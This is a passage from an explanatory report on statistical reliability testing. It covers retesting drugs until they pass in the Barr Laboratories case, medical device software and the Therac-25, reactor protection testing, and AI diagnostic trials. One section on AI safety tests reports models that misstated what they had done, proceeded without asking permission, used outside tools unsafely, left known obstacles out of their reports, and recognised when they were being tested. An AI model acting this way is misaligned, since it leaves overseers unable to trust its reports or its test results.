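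Old data may also stop applying when the design changes, just as NASA treats inspection records as invalid after a change in manufacturing. Zhao and colleagues handle this by asking how the failure rates before and after the change are related. Suppose the company is 80 percent sure that the old syringe met the 1 percent goal and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, the 20 percent and 10 percent doubts add up, so the company can be only 70 percent sure that the new syringe meets the goal, and it must test 51 units instead of 38. A company with no evidence about the effect of the change cannot use the old data.

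The method is conservative only for the claim it was built for. Salako and Muhammad point out that the least favorable prior for a bound on the failure rate differs from the one for the chance of no failures in the next thousand uses. The method also still assumes that trials are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

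## Barr Laboratories: retesting until a product passes

When a company counts earlier syringe trials toward a new test, leaving out one old failure can cut the size of the new test by more than half. A simpler way to leave out a failure is to rerun a failed test and report only the run that passed. The FDA calls this "testing into compliance". In 1993 a federal judge ruled on the limits of retesting by drug companies.

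### What repeated tries do to the odds

A syringe design that is 98 percent reliable has about a 30 percent chance of passing a 59-unit test. If the company runs the test up to three times with fresh syringes, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.304)³ = 66 percent

The same calculation for other designs gives:

| True reliability | One try | Up to three tries | Up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
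| 90% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 98% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 99% | 55% | 91% | over 99% |

After ten tries, the company could truthfully write that it tested 59 syringes and none failed. But a procedure that allows ten tries passes a 95 percent reliable design 39 percent of the time, so its confidence is 61 percent, not 95.

Counting the failed runs would reveal the problem. For a 95 percent reliable design, nine failed runs and one clean run would typically contain about 28 failures among 590 syringes. Together, the ten runs would support about 93.5 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence.

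Manufacturers are tempted to retest because a 59-unit test fails so many good designs. If a 98 percent reliable syringe fails its first run, its maker can reasonably think the result was wrong.

### The case against Barr

Barr Laboratories made 60 drug products when the US government sued it in 1992, after three rounds of critical FDA inspections. In February 1993, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey granted much of the injunction the government wanted.

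The dispute was mostly about two tests. In an assay, a laboratory measures the strength of a drug, often in a ground-up mixture of tablets, and the result usually has to be between 90 and 110 percent of the labeled amount. In a content uniformity test, it measures tablets one at a time to see whether they differ.

If an assay failed and Barr's laboratory could not find out why, two more analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. Results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, with an average of 90.3. If the average failed, Barr took a new sample from the batch. In earlier years it threw out the first result once a retest passed.

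The government argued that a single failing result with no explanation condemned the batch, even if it came from one tablet in a million. Wolin called that position extreme, but he also rejected Barr's two-out-of-three rule. He set these limits:

- A company must investigate a failing result before it retests. It may retest if the analyst made a mistake or the investigation finds no cause, but its written procedure must say when testing stops. If the manufacturing process or an operator caused the failure, passing retests cannot rescue the batch.
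- A company may take a new sample only if the official drug standards provide for it, or if there is evidence that the first sample did not represent the batch.
- Outlier tests, which identify results too far from the rest to be plausible, are acceptable for biological assays, whose results vary a lot. Companies may not use them to dismiss chemical results.
- Companies should generally avoid averaging, because an average can hide a failing result among passing ones.

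Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. One of them contained aspirin and codeine. One of the first ten tablets tested had 64.8 percent of the labeled codeine, below the absolute minimum of 75 percent. Barr tested 50 more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin pointed to the product's earlier uniformity problems and saw no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. The combined result supports him, since one bad tablet in 60 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to 7.7 percent of the batch being bad.

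He let Barr keep a batch of another drug on the market, although it had failed more than one kind of test. Barr had found that its analysts did not follow the protocol in the first two series of uniformity tests, and it had based its decision on all the data. Most of the batches he recalled had no documented cause for their failures.

### How many passes outweigh a failure

Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgment. In a footnote, he wrote that passing results in 3 of 4 or 5 of 6 tests could not overcome an unexplained failure, "but possibly 7 of 8". He took the figures from an FDA inspector's testimony and gave no calculation.

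Suppose a batch's true strength is exactly 90 percent, the lower limit, and measurement error is equally likely to push a result up or down. Each retest then has a 50 percent chance of passing. The chance of two passes in a row, which Barr required, is 25 percent. It falls to 12.5 percent for three, 3.1 percent for five and 0.8 percent for seven. Seven passes in a row are therefore fairly strong evidence that the batch is within the limit, provided that the retests' errors are independent. If every analyst uses the same miscalibrated instrument, seven passes may be little better evidence than one.

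In *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, the statistician Lynn Torbeck reviewed the arguments over how many retests drug companies should run. Torbeck found the industry's position inconsistent and concluded that seven passing results out of eight "may be as good as any".

### The FDA's rules for failing results

The FDA issued guidance on failing results in 2006 and revised it as *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022). The laboratory first looks for its own errors, ideally before discarding the tested solutions. If it finds clear evidence of an error, it invalidates the result and replaces it with a retest, but the company must keep the original data. If it finds no clear evidence of an error, the company investigates production as well.

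Companies must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results. The FDA does not specify the number. If a company identifies no error, it has no scientific basis for replacing the failing result with passing ones, and it must consider all the results when deciding whether to release the batch.

The company may still release the batch. In the FDA's example, an assay gives 89.5 percent against a minimum of 90, and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, and production records and other tests show nothing unusual. The first result is almost 90 standard deviations from the average of the retests, too far to be explained by ordinary measurement variation, so the company might conclude that it did not reflect the batch's quality. If the first result were 89 and the retests gave 90 and 91, the retests would tend to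 confirm that the drug is weak.

Some people in the industry thought regulators were applying the ruling too rigidly. An article in BioPharm International suggested that 5 percent of lots and tests could plausibly fall outside their limits even when the product was good. In Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED*, a former FDA official, Joel Davis, warned that companies might drop optional tests to avoid results that inspectors could misread. Because a strict rule for failures can discourage extra testing, it works best where someone other than the company decides how much testing to do.

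### After a failed design verification

A syringe test is more like the content uniformity test than the assay. Repeating an assay on the same ground-up powder checks whether the first measurement was correct. A company that tests 59 new syringes learns about those 59, and even if they all work, that is no reason to doubt that the earlier one jammed. Wolin made the same point about tablets, noting that passing and failing results from an uneven batch do not contradict each other.

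The company therefore has to find the root cause. Suppose one of the 59 syringes tested jams. If a misaligned test fixture caused the jam, the trial is invalid, much as a laboratory error invalidates a test result. The company also has to check whether the fixture affected the 58 syringes that passed. If it looks for mistakes only in failing trials, it will remove false failures but keep any false passes.

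If a flaw in the syringe caused the failure, such as a plunger that swells in damp air, the company changes the design and tests a new sample of 59. It can't add one new syringe to the 58 that worked, because those had the old design. The FDA's drug guidance also calls for redesign when failing results reveal a flaw in a product or process.

The second test is convincing only if the change was likely to fix the problem. Suppose that a successful change makes the syringe 99.9 percent reliable and an unsuccessful one leaves it at just under 95 percent. If changes like this one work half the time, a syringe that passes the 59-unit test has about a 95 percent chance of being the good version. If they work 1 time in 20, that chance is only about 51 percent. A company that makes a token change after each failure is in the second situation or worse, and its odds are close to those in the table of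 repeated tries. Engineers can support a change by recreating the jam in the old design and showing that the new one does not jam under the same conditions.

### Plans that allow a second look

A company that worries about failing by bad luck can plan for more than one try, as long as it accounts for the extra chances to pass. The simplest way is to divide the 5 percent risk among the tries. If a company wants up to three tries, each needs 80 syringes with no failures instead of 59. A 95 percent reliable design then has a 4.9 percent chance of passing at least once, and a 98 percent reliable design has a 49 percent chance. This method is wasteful because results from earlier tries don't count toward later ones. A single test of 124 syringes with two failures allowed gives the 98 percent reliable design a 55 percent chance of passing.

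A double sampling plan uses all the results. For example, a company could test 70 syringes, accept the design if none fails and reject it if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, the company tests 30 more and accepts the design only if all 30 work. A 95 percent reliable design passes this plan 4.9 percent of the time. The company that tested 59 syringes and added 34 after a failure had a 7.5 percent chance of passing such a design, because its first stage alone had almost a 5 percent chance of passing it. The 70-and-30 plan passes a 98 percent reliable design 43 percent of the time, about the same as testing 93 syringes with one failure allowed. It uses about 80 syringes on average.

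The official drug standards include a two-stage plan for content uniformity. As the US District Court for the District of New Jersey described it, the laboratory tests ten tablets, then 20 more if one is moderately outside the limits or the results vary too much. Barr's 50 extra codeine tablets were not part of that plan, and the worst tablet was too far outside the limits for the second stage to be appropriate.

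In a sequential test, the company checks the results after every trial. Abraham Wald developed the theory of these tests. One version tests whether a design is good, failing 1 percent of the time, or bad, failing 5 percent of the time. The design's score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The company accepts the design when the score reaches 20.

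That takes 73 successes in a row, and each failure adds about 39 more. If the design is only 95 percent reliable, the average score stays at 1 however long testing goes on, because

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

A score that averages 1 and can't be negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Because every failure stays in the score, the company can keep testing until the design passes without exceeding a 5 percent risk of passing one that isn't reliable enough. A 99 percent reliable design needs about 120 trials on average to pass.

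### AI models after a failed safety test

An AI developer can easily repeat Barr's mistake. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time. Rerunning a failed test on an unchanged model until it passes makes a false pass more likely, just as it does for syringes.

Retraining the model is closer to a redesign, so the new version needs its own full test, with fresh prompts drawn from the same test distribution. Training the model on the prompts it failed and then testing it on the same ones is like repairing a jammed syringe and testing it again. A pass may show only that the model has learned those answers.

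Developers can also produce new versions much faster than syringe makers can. If a developer tests ten versions that are all only 95 percent reliable and releases whichever passes first, the chance that one passes is again 39 percent. Requiring each version to pass 103 prompts without a failure, instead of 59, would lower that chance to 5 percent. Outsiders can make this correction only if they know how many versions the developer tested.

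In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had been due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. It sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

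OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and published its test results in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as people intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

In these accounts, a failed test stopped a release, and OpenAI later tested and released a different version. This is closer to a redesign than to Barr's retesting. As with the syringe, how much the later results add depends on whether the changes addressed the causes of the earlier failure. Comparing a model with its predecessor also differs from a 95/95 test, which uses a fixed limit. If each version could be slightly worse than the last, small declines could add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

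Unlike syringes, AI models may also be able to recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a full test with fresh prompts could overstate how safely it behaves in ordinary use.

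## Medical device software: why failure-free runs are not accepted as proof

A syringe maker that repeats a failed test at least uses new syringes each time, but a company testing the software in an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, runs the same program on every pump. Regulators do not accept a series of failure-free tests as proof that this software is safe, partly because of how software fails and partly because dangerous failures must be so rare.

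### One program, many copies

Unlike syringes, which vary in materials and assembly, copies of a program are identical. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) notes that a company can easily make thousands of copies that work exactly like the original, and that the hard part is getting the original right. If a company loads the same program onto 59 pumps and gives them all the same instructions, then, hardware faults aside, either all 59 work or all 59 fail, so the effective sample size is 1.

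Software failures still look random to the people who use it, because the inputs vary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a program is either correct or incorrect, and that chance enters through the inputs it receives. A fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever its triggering input arrives. The failure rate is therefore the share of inputs in real use that trigger a fault. A trial is one input, such as a prescription that a nurse types in, and 59 prescriptions drawn at random from real use would be 59 trials even on a single pump. (Reactor analysts also run one program 59 times with random inputs, but their claim is about the reactor.)

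The same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, as Zhao (2026) explains for software in general in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. Suppose an infusion pump miscalculates any dose entered with three decimal places. A children's hospital enters such a dose in 1 infusion in 50, and a general hospital in 1 in 5,000. The pump would pass a 59-trial test 99 percent of the time at the general hospital and 30 percent of the time at the children's hospital.

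Counting faults does not measure reliability either. Zhao discusses a study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, and installed eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The machine at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident.

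In March 1986 the operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor back up and corrected the letter. The program took about 8 seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. It moved one part of the machine into position for electrons but kept other settings for X-rays. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment.

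AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. The center started using the machine again on April 7. Four days later the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, who died within three weeks. The hospital's physicist then worked with her and found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription. He had to practice before he could type quickly enough to trigger it at will.

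With no overdoses in 500 patients, the zero-failure upper bound on the overdose rate is about 0.6 percent, so the record was compatible with an overdose for as many as 1 patient in 170. The bound also holds only if later treatments resemble earlier ones, but the operator got faster with experience, so she became more likely to trigger the fault as the failure-free record grew.

The older Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, new students edited prescriptions in unusual ways, and the machine sometimes blew fuses three times a week. Separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault injured no one. AECL relied more on software for this protection in the Therac-25.

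Leveson and Turner report that AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant hours of use. If those hours had been free of failures, they would have shown only that the software failed less often than about once in 900 hours, at 95 percent confidence.

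### Assuming that the software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, does not let companies claim a low probability for the software failure itself when they rate their software's risks. The original edition set the probability at 100 percent. The 2015 amendment replaced that passage with "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", as Johner Institute quotes it, and added that there is "no known method to guarantee 100% SAFETY for any kind of software".

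The company assumes that the software will fail, but not that the failure will cause harm. If a fault in a pump's software could run the motor at full speed, the company assumes that it does and works out what could happen to the patient. If a separate mechanical valve limits the flow, the patient may be unharmed. If nothing limits it, the patient could die. The company puts the software in one of three safety classes according to the worst harm that could result, and the higher classes require more development work. Safeguards outside the software can lower the class, so the Therac-20 would have fared better than the Therac-25 even though they shared a fault.

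Johner Institute argues that companies can't reasonably work with a probability of 100 percent, because the risk will usually come out as unacceptable, and that they should estimate how likely defects are. A program with a million hours of failure-free use is less risky than a new one. But a company has to decide how carefully to develop a program before there is any record of its use, and AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion shows how badly a company can misjudge the probability when it makes its own estimate.

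The FDA also bases its demands on severity. Its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Software* (2005) asked companies to rate their software's "level of concern", defined as "an estimate of the severity of injury that a device could permit or inflict". The definition did not include the probability of failure. The level was major if a failure could lead to death or serious injury, as with radiation treatment systems, and companies were to rate it before taking any safeguards into account. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced the three levels with two, basic and enhanced, which set how much documentation a company should submit. It also encourages companies to consider IEC 62304.

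### Evidence from inside the program

The FDA's 2002 guidance is still its fullest account of what it wants, although a later document replaced section 6, on software for production and quality systems, according to RAPS. The FDA wrote in 2002 that testing alone is usually "not sufficient" grounds for trusting a program to do its job, and warned that tests that find no errors may simply have been superficial. One of its principles is that "a successful test is one that finds an error", which is the opposite of how success-run testing defines success.

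Zhao distinguishes debug testing, done to find faults so that programmers can remove them, from acceptance testing, done to assess how the program will perform in use. Debug testers choose the hardest inputs they can think of, so their results, like those of highly accelerated life testing, don't give a failure rate.

The FDA asks companies to trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test, and back again. If a pump must sound an alarm when its tube is blocked, a reviewer can find the code that does this and the test that checks it. Tracing also reveals code that meets no requirement and requirements that nobody implemented. The FDA also asks for a hazard analysis, similar to an injector maker's risk analysis, that includes the safeguards against each harm.

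Programmers also inspect the code, which can reveal faults that no test triggers. The Therac-25's software let several tasks read and change the same data without properly coordinating them. A careful reader could have noticed this without reproducing the typing speed that triggered the failure.

In structural testing, testers choose inputs that run particular parts of the code. Suppose a pump runs a certain set of instructions only when its battery is low, which happens in 1 infusion in 1,000. Fifty-nine realistic trials would have a 6 percent chance of reaching those instructions, but a tester who has read the code can reach them on the first try. The FDA considers testing every outcome of every decision in the code the minimum for most products, but not enough where high integrity is required. Testing every path through a program is generally impossible, because even thirty yes-or-no decisions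 in a row give more than a billion paths.

Companies have to check the software again after every change. The FDA analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the defect came from a change made after the software's first release. A record of failure-free runs therefore applies only to the version tested, and even a small correction can make it out of date.

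None of this work produces a failure rate. The FDA acknowledges that it is difficult to link the completion of structural and functional tests to a product's reliability. A company could trace every requirement and test every branch without knowing whether its pump will fail once in a thousand infusions or once in a million.

### One failure in a billion hours

Testing cannot establish the rate of the most dangerous failures either. Regulators commonly require that catastrophic failures in a passenger aircraft's systems occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure.

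By the rule of three, showing this rate at 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running identical copies in parallel shortens the test, provided that each receives its own realistic inputs, but 10,000 copies running continuously would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated that testers of a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000.

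Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of a program and it runs for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again. After 2,700 failure-free hours, for example, the probability of another 2,700 is one half. A stronger prior does not solve the problem, because an assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without a failure must essentially have believed in that figure beforehand. Conservative Bayesian inference can limit the harm from an optimistic prior but can't replace the missing evidence.

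They also examined other kinds of evidence:

- Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because testers tend to meet the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure less than quadrupled.
- A good development method offers limited reassurance. If it has produced ten successful products out of ten, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or 92 percent.
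- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program. The real machine and its surroundings may not match the description.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently on 7 inputs in 10,000, at least two would fail together on about 1.5 inputs in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions had about this average failure rate over a million inputs, but failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs share a common cause of failure, as the parts of an injector can.

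Software can still be more reliable than these arguments allow anyone to show before release. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the Bell system's telephone switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Many medical devices fall between these extremes. To show that its pump fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours, a company would need 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand pumps could accumulate those hours in about four months if their inputs were realistic. But at that failure rate, 100,000 pumps each running 2,000 hours a year in hospitals would have 200 dangerous failures a year.

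### Sizewell B and modest claims

Butler and Finelli identified one kind of system for which testing could support even extreme reliability claims. If a system rarely receives an input and testers can run each input quickly, a few weeks of testing can represent a very long period of use. This table shows the expected wait for the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second, again for a 1 in a billion chance of failure in ten hours.

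| Inputs the system receives in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warned that these figures are optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input.

A reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, belongs near the bottom of the table. The one at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two parts, and UK Parliament's *Sizewell B* records a minister explaining that only the primary one uses computers. The claim for that part was modest, a failure on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, at 99 percent confidence. The success-run formula gives

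ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9

or 4,603 demands without a failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that testers put the final version through 5,000 simulated demands. With no failures, that supports a rate of about 1 in 1,086.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets conditions for this kind of test that a reactor protection system can meet unusually well. Test demands must follow the same distribution as real ones, so engineers list the events that could trigger a shutdown, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and estimate how often each occurs. Tests must be independent, and operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so the software always starts from the same state. Testers must be able to recognize every failure, which is easy when the right response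 to every simulated event is to shut down. If the system fails a test, engineers correct the software and start again from zero, which avoids Barr's mistake of counting only the tests that passed.

The estimated frequencies are the weakest part, because serious reactor accidents are too rare to count. Test equipment is a problem too. At Sizewell B, testers could get the hardware for only one component of the system. Bishop and Povyakalo show how to combine separate tests of components without assuming that they fail independently. Suppose three different programs vote on whether to shut down the reactor, and each passes 2,500 tests. The system fails only if at least two programs fail together. In the worst case, two of them contain the same fault and both sets of tests must have missed it, so the results support the same bound as 5,000 tests of the whole system.

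British regulators treat statistical testing as one of several independent checks, and also require evidence that the manufacturer followed good practice and met the relevant standards. The method is still used there. Kuball (2024), in slides for the power company EDF Energy, describes random tests drawn from a model of expected use. For a newer reactor design, ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records a proposal for 5,000 tests on the real equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator. Showing a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence takes 46,050 failure-free tests, so 50,000 would be enough if all of them passed.

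*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, which criticizes many such calculations, notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, while recognizing that this testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

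### Statistical testing of a medical device

The FDA's 2002 guidance describes statistical testing as a way to provide "further assurance" that software is dependable, using random inputs drawn from expected, hazardous or malicious use. It says this testing can turn up rare conditions that neither the designers nor the testers had thought of. But the FDA wants structural and functional testing first, on a program that has stopped changing. The FDA and the British nuclear regulators therefore agree that clean runs can add to other evidence but can't replace it. The British regulators also attach a number to the result.

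That number is harder to get for an infusion pump than for a protection system. A pump runs for days without a reset, so an early keystroke can affect what happens hours later, and a trial might have to be a whole course of treatment. A wrong dose is also harder to spot than a reactor that fails to shut down, because the testers need to work out the right dose for every prescription.

Statistical testing might have caught the Therac-25's fault. If 1 treatment in 2,000 included a quick correction from X-rays to electrons, 4,603 realistic simulated treatments would have had a 90 percent chance of including at least one such correction, while 59 would have had a 3 percent chance. Testers could also have simulated these corrections more often than they occur and adjusted the estimate accordingly. Either approach would have required simulated operators who typed as fast as the one in Tyler, because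 with slower beginners the program could have passed any number of trials.

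## AI diagnostic devices: performance goals and lower confidence bounds

The FDA relies much more on statistics when it reviews AI that reads medical images. A programmer can point to the code that sounds a pump's alarm, but not to a line that recognizes a damaged retina in software trained on a million image patches, so the company measures how often the software is right on a sample of patients. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears. In crack inspection, sensitivity corresponds to the detection rate and specificity to one minus the false-call rate.

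### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. The company IDx designed IDx-DR to check for the disease in ordinary clinics. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. In April 2018, it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image.

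*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no diagnosed retinopathy at 10 primary care clinics in 2017. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took four pictures of each patient. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera, and three experts at a reading center graded them without knowing the software's results. IDx froze the software before the trial, and a contractor prevented the company from accessing it until the trial ended.

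Both the software and the experts produced a result for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5 percent). It gave no result for 33 other patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had more than mild disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the sensitivity to 83 percent, but the label's instructions are to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

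### What the trial had to show

A performance goal is a fixed figure that a device's result, usually its lower confidence bound, must exceed. In the IDx-DR trial, the lower bound for sensitivity was 81.8 percent, below the 85 percent that accounts of the trial often give as the goal. They often give the specificity goal as 82.5 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues put ">85%" beside their sensitivity result in the abstract, and the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, calls the 85 and 82.5 percent figures performance thresholds.

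The trial's methods explain the discrepancy. The statistical test had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, each with a 2.5 percent risk of error. The higher figures were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the researchers assumed when calculating how many patients they needed.

| | Figure to rule out | Figure assumed in planning | Result | Lower bound |
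|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% |

The results differ slightly from the raw counts because the researchers used a regression model. The trial showed with 97.5 percent confidence that sensitivity was above 75 percent, but only the estimate was above 85 percent. For the exact lower bound to exceed 85 percent, the software would have had to flag 179 of the 198 patients, six more than it did. Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case, in which the software was wrong about all 40 patients who had no expert grade. Sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent, with a lower bound of 76.7 percent. They concluded that the trial would still have succeeded, which is correct only for the 75 percent goal.

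Requiring only that the estimate exceed a fixed figure is a weak test, because software with a true sensitivity of exactly 85 percent would score above 85 percent in about half of all trials. But with 198 diseased patients, any estimate above 85 percent has a lower confidence bound of about 80 percent or higher, so the looser reading of the goals still sets a reasonable standard.

The researchers based the 85 and 82.5 percent figures on "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", so feasibility influenced them, as it did the FDA's target for emergency injectors. The figures look less lenient when compared with the performance of ophthalmologists, who detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by examining eyes directly in three earlier studies that used the same grading scale.

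The FDA also considered what happens when the software misses a case. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch it. Rescreening helps mainly because the disease gets easier to see, since the software tends to give the same answer about an unchanged eye. The software flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight.

### Ninety out of a hundred

Suppose a company tests its software on 100 patients with a disease, the software flags 90, and the goal is a lower confidence bound on sensitivity of at least 80 percent. The exact two-sided 95 percent interval runs from 82.4 to 95.1 percent, so the software passes. With 88 patients flagged, the lower bound would be 79.98 percent and it would narrowly fail.

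At the matching one-sided confidence of 97.5 percent, a success-run test could support the same claim with only 17 diseased patients and no misses. But software that really detects 90 percent of cases would pass that test only 17 percent of the time, and the 100-patient test 70 percent of the time. Software that detects 85 percent would pass the 100-patient test 16 percent of the time. Makers of diagnostic AI plan for misses because nobody expects the software to be perfect, and a run without misses would mostly be luck.

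### Why patients count as trials

Running a program repeatedly on one input gives only one trial, as with the infusion pumps, but in the IDx-DR study each patient supplied a different input. The protocol defined the patients as adults with diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy who visit a primary care clinic, so the bound applies to a population that a doctor can recognize. For each patient, the researchers compared one answer from the software with one correct answer, based on the worse eye.

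The trial also tested the staff and the camera, which affect the results. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97 percent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop and attribute it partly to less practiced photographers, a less selected group of patients, and a stricter answer key. The experts in the clinical trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as the software did, so the ten points probably overstate how much worse the software did in clinics.

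The claim was also modest enough to test. If software misses about one case in eight, a sample of 198 will include some misses, but no practical trial would detect a failure rate of one in a billion. The FDA still required its usual software evidence in addition to the trial, so IDx also had to submit a hazard analysis, traced requirements and verification records.

### Goals for later devices

IDx-DR had no predicate, meaning no earlier device that the FDA could compare it with. A company in that position can use the De Novo process, in which the FDA classifies the new type of device and sets special controls, the requirements that every device of that type must meet. Later companies can then use the shorter 510(k) process and show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

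The special controls for retinal software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require companies to test the software under its expected conditions of use and give a confidence interval for every measure. They set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so each company has to justify its own performance goals.

AEYE-DS, a later retinal device, had performance goals of 82 percent for sensitivity and 87 percent for specificity. According to Innolitics, both goals applied to the one-sided 97.5 percent lower confidence bound. With one photograph per eye, the software met both. With two, its specificity bound was 85.2 percent, below the goal, but the FDA still cleared it. The raw counts for IDx-DR give lower bounds of 81.1 percent for sensitivity and 86.5 percent for specificity, so it would have narrowly missed both AEYE-DS goals. By August 2026, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening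 for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) had reported three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total.

Triage software moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue without offering a diagnosis. People often say that its lower bounds must exceed 80 percent. The accuracy requirements in the special controls contain no such figure, and companies have used several:

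| Software | Looks for | Sensitivity, lower bound | Specificity, lower bound | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmTriage | Breast cancer | 83.6% | 86.4% | 80.7% and 82.6%, from radiologists' results |
| Lunit | Fluid around the lungs | 86.7% | 91.1% | 85% for both |
| Lunit | Collapsed lung | 85.6% | 88.2% | 85% for both |
| HALO | Blocked brain artery | 86.6% | 80.6% | An earlier device's results |

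Every bound in the table is above 80 percent, which may be why 80 percent sounds like a rule. The Lunit and HALO figures come from Innolitics summaries, and the cmTriage figures come from the clearance documents (FDA, 2019).

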